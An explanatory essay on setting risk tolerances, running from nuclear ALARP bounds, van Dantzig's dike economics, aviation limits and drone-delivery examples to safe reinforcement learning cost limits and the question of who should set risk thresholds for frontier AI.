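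Under ALARP, an upper bound caps the risk. Below that bound, the operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of a further reduction exceeds the price of the harm it would prevent, multiplied by a factor that favours safety. Two plants under the same bounds can therefore end up with different risks because safety costs more at one of them. The multiplying factor is the weak point. The government intends to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith.

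Neither bound is absolute. An old plant whose risk is above the upper bound may keep running if its operator shows that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term, but ONR then expects a plan to reduce the risk. The lower bound mainly concerns the regulator's workload. In a July 2026 consultation paper, ONR (2026) renames it from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level" and says that inspectors should not ask for more safety once a plant meets it.

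The draft also raises some of the radiation doses below which inspectors stop asking for further safety improvements. For people outside the site, the yearly level rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. ONR's reasons include the doses around nuclear sites, how accurately they can be measured, and the characteristics of existing and modern plants. So the new number, like the aviation figure, is partly based on existing performance. ONR plans to finish the document by the end of 2026 and to update the bounds after a government panel reports on them.

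### Balancing the cost of safety against the damage

Following precedent doesn't work for a new problem, and it repeats any mistake in the old standard. An alternative is to calculate the tolerance from costs. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the mathematician David van Dantzig did this for dikes in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956).

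In its simplest form, the problem is to choose how many metres h to add to a dike. Each metre costs k. A flood causes damage D, and its yearly probability falls exponentially with height:

p(h) = p₀ × exp(−h / L)

Here p₀ is the present probability and L is the decay length, the extra height that divides the probability by about 2.7. With a discount rate of r, a yearly expected loss of D × p that continues for ever is worth D × p / r today. The planner therefore has to

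minimise k × h + D × p(h) / r

Another metre is worth adding as long as it costs less than the damage it avoids. At the best height the two are equal, so k = D × p / (r × L), which gives

best yearly probability = k × r × L / D

Take some round figures. A metre of dike costs 40 million, the discount rate is 2%, the decay length is 0.4 metres and a flood would cause damage of 20 billion. Then

40 million × 0.02 × 0.4 / 20 billion = 0.000016

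or one flood in 62,500 years. If the present probability is one in 300, the dike needs another 2.1 metres, which costs 85 million. The remaining expected damage is worth 16 million today, compared with 3.3 billion if nobody raises the dike.

The present probability doesn't appear in the formula. A dike in poor condition needs more work, but the target is the same.

The damage is the hardest input to estimate, and underestimating it costs more than overestimating it. If the true damage is ten times the estimate, the dike is 0.92 metres too low and the total cost is 107 million above the minimum. If the true damage is a tenth of the estimate, the dike is 0.92 metres too high and the total cost is 22 million above the minimum. It is therefore better to estimate on the high side when the damage is very uncertain.

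The formula also leaves out who suffers. Suppose a neighbouring district needs the same length of dike but has only a hundredth as much to lose. Its best probability is one flood in 625 years, so its residents would be flooded a hundred times as often. A planner who finds this unfair can add a limit on each resident's risk, but can't get that limit from the formula.

Other inputs involve judgement too. Doubling the discount rate doubles the tolerance, and D must include a price for deaths. The planner could use the price of harm to choose the dike's height directly, but a tolerance lets engineers design for one flood in 62,500 years without repeating the economics.

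### What people accept

A planner can look for evidence of the risks people already accept instead of setting a price. One source is their behaviour, and economists call the preferences inferred from it revealed preferences. Suppose driving gives the average resident a one-in-20,000 chance of dying each year, and residents keep driving. A regulator might conclude that a factory should be allowed to expose them to the same risk.

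But residents choose to drive and get the benefit themselves, while most of the factory's benefit goes to its owner. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. Adjusting for this lowers the factory's limit to one in 20 million. A regulator could therefore use the same facts about driving to support either this limit or one 1,000 times higher, depending on whether it regards living near the factory as a choice.

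Behaviour can also reflect ignorance or a lack of alternatives. Someone with no bus service may drive despite thinking the roads far too dangerous.

The other way to get a number is to ask people directly, a method called stated preference. This can cover risks that don't exist yet and lets people object to risks they currently put up with. However, few people have a settled view on whether one in 100,000 is acceptable and one in 10,000 is not. Their answers may depend on whether the interviewer says "one in 10,000 per year" or "one death a year in a town of 10,000", even though both describe the same risk for that town.

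The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a guide to these methods. People choose between options, each with benefits and costs as well as a risk, so no level of risk is acceptable in every decision. An operation that kills 5% of patients is a good choice for a disease that otherwise kills half of them. It becomes a bad choice once a drug can cure the disease with a 1% risk of death, even if the patients' attitude to risk hasn't changed.

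This objection is a strong reason not to copy a number from one field to another. It is a weaker reason not to set a tolerance for one recurring kind of decision, as long as someone reviews the number when the alternatives change.

### Choosing from a trade-off curve

A planner can take the alternatives into account by trying many tolerances, working out the best action for each, and showing the results to whoever has to decide. Kim and Jang's sweep on simulated sepsis patients provides the data for an example. Here are the gains in survival from each loosening of the limit on exceeding the treatment budget:

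| Tolerance raised from | to | Survival gained (points) | Gain per point of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 10% | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 20% | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 30% | 9.7 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 40% | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 50% | 6.4 | 0.64 |

The last column helps because a hospital manager may find an exchange easier to judge than a probability. A manager who wants at least 0.95 points of survival for each extra point of tolerance should stop at 30%, and one who wants at least a full point should stop at 10%. Their requirements are almost the same, but survival is 63.0% at a tolerance of 30% and 43.5% at 10%. The curve is nearly straight between these tolerances, so a small difference in values or error in the estimates can move the choice from one end of the range to the other.

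These exchange rates use the tolerance and not the actual overrun rate, which can be well below it, so the manager should see both.

### Fitting the number to a favourite

A decision-maker who can already see the results can easily choose a tolerance to fit the action they prefer, because every action meets a tolerance equal to its own risk. In the five-action example, someone who wants action E needs only to declare that a risk of one in 100 is acceptable. The tolerance then no longer restrains the decision, but makes it look like the result of applying a safety standard.

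A trade-off curve is a reasonable way to choose a tolerance, because what is given up for safety is a good reason to prefer one number to another. The problem is choosing the number to permit a favoured action. Suppose a manager sets a limit of 1% for a project with an estimated risk of 0.8%. A new study then puts the risk at 1.2%, and the manager raises the limit to 1.5%. The harm and the project's value haven't changed, so the only reason for the new limit is that the project would have failed the old one.

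ONR gives inspectors a similar warning about plants that may need to run at a higher risk for a limited period, for instance during an unusual repair. Inspectors should be wary if the operator keeps extending the period because the work isn't finished. They should also reject a case that relies only on averaging. A plant that runs for one month at a yearly rate of one in 1,000, and has no risk for the rest of the year, averages one in 12,000. That is within the public bound only because the average includes the eleven months without risk.

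A partial remedy is to set the number before anyone knows which actions will pass, or to show the decision-maker the curve without the names of the actions. Another is to choose the number using one set of cases and apply it to others. Liu and colleagues chose a limit of 0.25 for their insulin controller based on results in the simulator, so those results aren't independent evidence that 0.25 is safe.

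### Cost limits that suit the task

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often openly adjust the limit to suit the task, because they want to compare algorithms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses limits of 5 to 40 for six simulated robot tasks. In three, a robot must run fast without exceeding a speed limit. In the others, it must reach a target, push a box or press the right button without hitting obstacles. Each step over the speed limit, or each collision, counts as 1 toward the task's limit.

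They argue that a single limit for all tasks would be uninformative because it would be too loose for easy tasks and too tight for hard ones. To check this, they repeated the tests with a limit of 20 for every task. The table shows the reward earned by an algorithm that knew the true costs.

| Task | Limit set for the task | Reward | Reward with a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
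| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Reaching a target | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Pushing a box | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Pressing a button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

On the last two tasks, reward fell by 62% and 71%. Li and colleagues overstate this drop when they describe it as a collapse to "near zero", because the algorithm still earned a positive reward. Its average cost stayed just under 20 on both tasks, so the tighter limit was achievable. But the tighter limit made the comparison less useful, because three of the four algorithms earned nearly the same reward for pushing the box.

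For the running robots, making the limit four times looser raised the reward by at most 7%. If speeding were dangerous, such a small gain would be a strong argument for keeping the limit at 5.

Setting limits by difficulty makes sense in a benchmark but not in real use. The button task has the loosest limit, 40 collisions in an episode of 1,000 steps, because it is the hardest. It would be strange to allow that many near people, since a collision hurts just as much when the robot's task is difficult. A harder task could justify more risk if it were also more valuable, but these limits don't reflect the value of the task.

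### Learning the limit from examples

Li and colleagues' main proposal infers both the costs and the limit from people's judgements, so nobody has to state a number. For each pair of recorded runs, a person says which is safer and whether each is safe enough. A model learns to give every run a cost, with zero as the dividing line between safe and unsafe. The robot then learns a policy whose average cost is at most zero.

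The usual model for such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the preference for a run depend on the difference between the two costs:

P(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂))

The model can rank every run correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose nine runs out of ten are 1 unit below the true limit and the tenth is 20 above it. The average is 1.1 above the limit, so the policy is unsafe. If the model gives the nine runs a cost of −1 and the tenth a cost of 2, it ranks and classifies all ten correctly. But it understates the rare bad run so much that the average falls to −0.7 and the policy passes.

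To counter this, Li and colleagues train the model to push the cost of unsafe runs above a margin δ, not just above zero. Another training term rewards variation in the costs, which gives the robot a clearer signal to learn from.

| Task | True limit | True cost with the usual model | True cost with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Pushing a box | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
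| Pressing a button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The new method stayed within the hidden limit on all three tasks. In the box task, the robot earned a reward of 3.20, compared with 4.77 for the algorithm that was given the true costs.

However, the judgements in the robot tests came from a program that knew the true costs and the limit. The method therefore recovered a number that the researchers had already chosen, and the tests don't show whether real people would supply a sensible one. The learned costs were still closer to the true ones than the usual model's when 10% of the comparisons for the target task were wrong, but not when 30% were.

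The choice of margin δ affects how much harm the robot does. On the target task, the true cost was 28.1 with no margin, 18.5 with a margin of 1 and 16.5 with a margin of 2. The method adjusts δ during later training so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share people report, which reduces the need to set it by hand. But Li and colleagues judged the starting value of 1 best by comparing results with the true costs, which a developer with only people's judgements wouldn't know.

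Rare, severe harm is unlikely to appear in the examples people judge. The robot tests used 20,000 queries. If a hazard has a one-in-a-million probability per run, there is a 98% chance that 20,000 runs will include no case of it. People would be judging only runs that ended well, and a reckless run that ended well by luck may look safe. A developer could show them simulated disasters, but would then have to decide how often to include them, which raises the question of probability again.

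Bai and colleagues' policy takes the limit as an input. This postpones the choice, but somebody must still set a limit before the system goes into use.

### How severity and scale should change the number

Whatever the method, the tolerance should be lower when the harm is worse. The FAA's limits fall by a factor of 100 at each step:

| Class of failure | Effect on passengers | Highest probability per flight-hour |
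|---|---|---|
| Minor | discomfort | one in 1,000 |
| Major | distress, possibly injuries | one in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people | one in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths | one in a billion |

ONR's limits for accidents that expose people off the site to radiation fall tenfold for each tenfold increase in dose, up to a top band for the largest doses. Similarly, doubling the damage in Van Dantzig's formula halves the best probability. This rule is reasonable when ten small losses are about as bad as one loss ten times the size. If a town could recover from losing ten houses every few years but not from losing all its houses at once, the tolerance should fall faster than the damage rises.

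A limit on each person's risk can't replace a limit on large accidents. Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant, and an accident would kill 100 of them at random. Each resident's yearly risk is a hundredth of the accident's yearly probability, so ONR's upper bound of one in 10,000 per person per year would allow such an accident once a century. ONR's separate upper bound for accidents that kill 100 or more people is one in 100,000 per year. In this case, that limit is a thousand times stricter and lowers each resident's yearly risk to one in 10 million.

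The effect of scale depends on whether the cost of safety grows with the number of people or machines at risk. A second, identical district behind its own dike doubles both the damage at stake and the cost of each extra metre, so the best probability for each dike stays the same. Software is different, because a company pays once for an improvement that protects every copy. If n machines run the same program, the van Dantzig formula becomes

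best probability per machine = k × r × L / (n × D)

where k is now the cost of a unit of safety work and L is the amount of work that divides the probability by about 2.7. A company that goes from 1,000 machines to a million should make its tolerance per machine a thousand times stricter, which leaves the expected number of accidents across all its machines where it was.

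## Who should choose the tolerance?

Van Dantzig's formula gives a tolerance only after someone has put a monetary value on the damage, including deaths. Whoever sets that value largely determines the tolerance, and people with different things at stake will set different values.

Take a company that delivers parcels by drone in a city. The hazard is that a drone falls and kills a passer-by. At least five parties could set the limit:

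| Who chooses | What they know | What they gain from a looser limit | What they lose if a drone kills someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | how drones fail, and how often | an easier design task | perhaps a reputation or a job |
| Customer | how much a fast delivery is worth | faster, cheaper parcels | usually nothing |
| Company | flight records and the cost of safety | lower costs, more sales | compensation, customers, perhaps its licence |
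| People below | their own lives and streets | little, unless they also order parcels | possibly their lives |
| Regulator | accidents at every company | fewer complaints from the industry | public trust |

The engineer can best estimate how likely a crash is, but usually works for the company and knows no more than anyone else about how to weigh a late parcel against a life.

The company knows what each safety measure costs, but it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose it is worth £5 million and its worst possible crash would cause £500 million of damage. Van Dantzig's best probability is inversely proportional to the damage, so if the company counts only its own losses, its tolerance will be a hundred times looser than if it counted everybody's, even if it calculates correctly.

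People on the ground have the opposite bias. Those who never order anything lose nothing from a ban, so they have no reason to accept even a one-in-a-billion risk.

A regulator can weigh both the harms and the benefits, but it has interests too. It may be too strict, because a death leads to an inquiry, while nobody investigates the deliveries that a strict limit prevented. It may also be too lenient, because its staff deal with the industry every week and hear from passers-by only after an accident.

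### When the customer gains and a stranger is hit

Suppose the customer can choose how the drone flies, and a death counts as a loss of £2 million:

| Flight | Worth to the customer | Chance of killing a passer-by | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | £0 | one in a billion | £0.002 | about £0 |
| Normal | £2 | one in 100 million | £0.02 | £1.98 |
| Fast | £3 | one in 500,000 | £4 | −£1 |

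A limit on the customer's own risk of death applies to the wrong person, because the customer waits indoors and has no chance of being hit. However strict the limit is, it allows all three flights, and the customer picks the fast one.

The company could instead ask customers how much risk to other people they accept, but passers-by are exposed to the combined risk from all the customers' choices. If customers choose a normal flight for 9,000 of 10,000 deliveries a year and a fast one for the other 1,000, the fast flights cause 96% of the expected deaths, so the customers who chose them have largely set the risk for everyone below.

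Making customers pay for the harm has a limited effect, because they can't lose more than they have. For a customer with £100,000 in savings, a fast flight adds an expected cost of 20p instead of £4, so it is still the best choice. Compulsory insurance would restore the full £4, but whoever set the compensation for a death would then be choosing the tolerance.

The insulin controller is different because the same patient gets the benefit and bears the harm. A patient who prefers a slightly higher risk of low blood sugar to constant high readings can reasonably choose that, provided someone explains what the controller's score means.

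### Expertise and consent

An engineer can estimate that a normal flight kills someone once in 100 million trips, but can't measure whether that is rare enough. Two engineers could agree on every probability and cost and still disagree about the tolerance, because one thinks passers-by shouldn't bear any risk for other people's convenience.

Koessler and colleagues identify three value judgments behind any such limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. Similarly, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) argued in *Facts vs. Fears* that even for hazards with plentiful statistics, such as car accidents, policy requires human judgment at some point. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, concludes that the public has to decide the acceptable failure rate, rather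 than engineers or companies that certify themselves.

By this argument, engineers have no special authority to choose the tolerance, but they often choose it because nobody else has. When Liu and colleagues set their insulin controller's limit at 0.25, they weighed low blood sugar against high blood sugar on the patients' behalf.

Consent is another reason the engineer and the customer should not choose the tolerance alone. People may accept risks that nobody may impose on them, which is why a surgeon asks the patient and an astronaut can volunteer. The passer-by has not agreed to the risk. However, requiring everyone exposed to agree would forbid almost everything. If 1,000 people live under the route and each independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is 37%.

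The company could try to buy their agreement. A normal flight is worth £2 to the customer and does 2p of expected harm, so the customer could pay the residents 20p, ten times that harm, and still gain £1.80. But each of the 1,000 residents would get a fiftieth of a penny per flight, and any one of them could hold out for more. A public body that decides for all of them avoids this problem. Its claim to decide for them depends on representing them, so it is weaker where the people exposed can't vote or object.

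### Objections to leaving it to a regulator

Regulators know less than companies about the systems they regulate. This hinders them more in checking whether a company meets a tolerance than in choosing one, because the number of deaths a city will accept doesn't depend on how a drone's motor works. But that number does depend on what safety costs, which the company has a reason to exaggerate. Koessler and colleagues note that fixing a limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but also strengthens its incentive to underestimate the risk.

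Another objection is that a regulator who follows public opinion will repeat the public's mistakes. Slovic and colleagues warn that faulty perceptions of a hazard are likely to misdirect efforts to protect people from it. People also often ignore a hazard once it seems unlikely enough, even if the loss would be catastrophic, so polling residents on whether they prefer one in 500,000 or one in 100 million would probably reveal little.

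Giving a group of residents time, evidence and concrete options seems more promising. In the drone example, they could compare letting some customers choose fast flights, which would cause about one death every 480 years, with keeping all flights normal, which would cause one every 10,000 years. *Bounding the Black Box* calls for this kind of structured public deliberation. It adds that some uses of AI, such as emergency response and sorting urgent patients, have no accident record or existing consensus from which to derive a number, so the deliberation has to create one.

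Critics can also object that a uniform limit ignores local differences. For example, a single limit on crashes per flight is the same for a drone over farmland as for one over a market. A limit on deaths is better, because it allows more crashes where fewer people are below. Regulators can also vary the limit by location. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

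### A ceiling that others may only lower

The parties don't have to fight over a single number. A regulator can set a ceiling and let companies and users choose anything stricter, so that the tolerance in force is

ε = min( ε of the regulator, ε of the company, ε of the user )

Safe sets are nested, so only the actions that the strictest party allows remain. Suppose the regulator's ceiling is one in 10 million per flight. This rules out fast flights for everyone, and if the customers who would have chosen them switch to normal flights, the expected deaths fall by 95%. Customers who want to be more careful can still choose a slow flight.

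A stricter tolerance is safer only for the hazard it limits, but the scheme relies on stricter always being safer. A patient who sets a very low tolerance for low blood sugar, for example, may spend more time with high blood sugar. The ceiling therefore has to cover every serious hazard, including those of the fallback action.

Four California energy companies, SCE, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E, filed their *Joint Survey Report Regarding Risk Tolerance Approaches* with the state's utilities commission in July 2026. On the question "whose risk tolerance is it?", their survey of industries found that regulators often set a baseline and companies add their own limits.

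| Industry | What the regulator sets | What companies set |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | a neighbour's risk of sudden death from the plant, at most 0.1% of their risk from other accidents | often stricter limits |
| Spaceflight | baselines that depend on the mission, especially on whether it has a crew | stricter limits if they wish |
| Chemicals | numerical limits in Britain; in the US, a duty to assess hazards but no general number | their own criteria where the regulator gives none |
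| Pipelines (US) | minimum safety standards, no number | an intolerable level of risk, at nearly half of the operators in a 2016 study |
| Airline operations | a duty to run a safety-management system, no number | their own limits |
| California's large energy utilities | a duty to explain their approach, no number for safety | their own approach |

Only the top two rows clearly describe a ceiling that companies may lower. In several others, the regulator sets a procedure as the baseline, and any number comes from the company. (Airline operations are separate from aircraft design, where the FAA does set probabilities.) The survey also reports that limits are often stricter for risks people haven't chosen, as the argument from consent would suggest.

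The four companies have a stake in the matter. The survey repeatedly stresses that other industries try hard to avoid catastrophes, and that it found no utilities commission requiring companies to judge catastrophes by their expected value alone. A more cautious rule can justify more safety spending, and utilities ask the commission to let them recover that cost from customers. So whether a company gains from a looser limit depends on who pays for safety.

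The commission has studied safety risk since a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010, but it has not adopted an explicit safety tolerance. It has adopted one for electricity bills. The chance that market changes will raise PG&E's average rate more than 10% above what was expected must be no greater than 1 in 20. The commission chose this limit on value at risk on behalf of the customers who would pay.

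### Who sets the limit for frontier AI?

Companies that build the most capable AI models are in the same position as the drone company, but a catastrophe could harm people anywhere, including in countries whose governments have no authority over the AI companies. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define the tolerance as the total risk from AI that society is willing to accept. They argue that regulators should in principle set it through democratically legitimate processes, as in aviation.

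Without such a limit, a developer still sets a tolerance through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't tell what that tolerance is. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to state their own tolerances in the meantime. Developers should consult the public, seek guidance from regulators, and justify any large departure from other industries' norms.

One illustrative limit is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If 12 developers each adopted that limit and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack per year could reach 72%. Each developer can limit only its own contribution to the total risk, which is a reason for a regulator to set the limit even if every company has good intentions.

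In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend setting thresholds through deliberation among many stakeholders. This could include people whom neither the developer nor the regulator represents, but someone still has to decide who takes part and what happens if they disagree.

Governments have made little progress toward setting a numerical tolerance. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the European Union said they would define some too. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) consulted 166 experts and the public for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, and wrote that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. In April 2026, *Bounding the Black Box* reported that no major jurisdiction had set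 an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI.

The law mostly has companies write their own rules. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a safety framework. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the code calls for criteria that determine when a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for later gains in capability, weaknesses in testing and ways around the safeguards. But it lets companies express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The company chooses the limit and the state enforces it, which is nearly the reverse of a ceiling that companies may only lower. A company that writes a vague framework also has fewer specific commitments it could be fined for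 violating.

### Capability thresholds as a substitute

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on how well they define a risk tolerance. Meta came first with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and nearly all the others were below 10%. Campos and Papadatos co-wrote the evaluation, and its criteria come from their own proposal, so the percentages partly measure agreement with that proposal. But the main finding, that no company combined a severity with a probability and none documented how it arrived at a tolerance, doesn't depend on the scoring.

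Some companies had defined what counts as severe harm. For misuse, xAI's threshold was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or caused economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's figures are at least ten times higher for people and a hundred times higher for money. Neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept.

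Companies rely on capability thresholds instead, some of them quite precise. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, for example, was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. The advantage is that a developer can test what a model can do far more easily than it can estimate the probability of a disaster.

Capability, safeguards and tolerance are linked, however. Campos and colleagues point out that once two of them are fixed, the third follows. Suppose a model has reached a level at which 5% of serious attempts to attack a power grid would succeed without safeguards:

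| Attempts per year | Share the safeguards stop | Chance of a successful attack per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 1% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 39% |

A company that requires safeguards to stop 90% of attempts has accepted a risk of about 10% per year, whether or not it has done the calculation. If the number of attempts grows to 100, the risk rises to 39% even though the model and safeguards haven't changed. A capability threshold can't reflect that increase. According to the evaluation, 10 of the 12 companies did little or nothing to monitor such outside factors.

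Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company define a risk tolerance, use it to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for its decisions, because risk estimates are still too unreliable. The companies in the evaluation had mostly relied on capability thresholds without defining a risk tolerance. None of them made a case in advance that its safeguards would keep the risk within a stated tolerance.

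The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that safety decisions may become more ad hoc without predefined thresholds. But a predefined threshold can drift if it depends on what others do, and several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If each new model may be 10% riskier than a rival's latest one, ten rounds of releases can make the risk 2.6 times as high without any company breaking its rule.

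### Can a survey supply the number?

Surveys are one way to find out what risks society accepts. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, of whom 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would reject a 1% risk of catastrophe even in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%.

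The aviation answer doesn't specify a unit, so the 94% could have meant a limit on deaths per use, a limit on total deaths per year, or neither. Noetel gives the risk of death in commercial aviation as one in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. Suppose a billion people each use AI ten times a day. At one death per 30 million uses, AI would kill about 120,000 people a year. A limit of 150 deaths a year in total would be about 800 times stricter.

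The same problem affects the headline figure of 4,000, which compares aviation with forecasts of a 2% to 12% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. A 2% risk is 600,000 times the risk of one flight, but only 800 times the risk of taking ten flights a year until 2100.

The question about a 1% risk states a probability, but the answers give only a rough upper bound on the tolerance. A regulator could cite them to support a tolerance just below 1%, or cite the aviation answer to support one in 30 million, which is 300,000 times stricter. The support for a delay shows that people say they would wait to reduce the risk from 5% to 0.5%, but not that they find 0.5% acceptable.

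Opinions also change faster than a safety standard should. In a 2026 Lowy Institute poll, 64% of Australians said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, 12 percentage points more than in 2024.

Even a loose reading of these answers conflicts with some expert estimates. UQ News (2026) reported in June that experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for five of 24 kinds of AI risk, even with pragmatic safety measures. If the experts are right, a regulator who set a tolerance of 1% over the same period would have to demand much stronger measures or stop some AI development.

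The survey is better evidence about who should choose the tolerance than about what it should be. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and when they had to pick one, 74% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.
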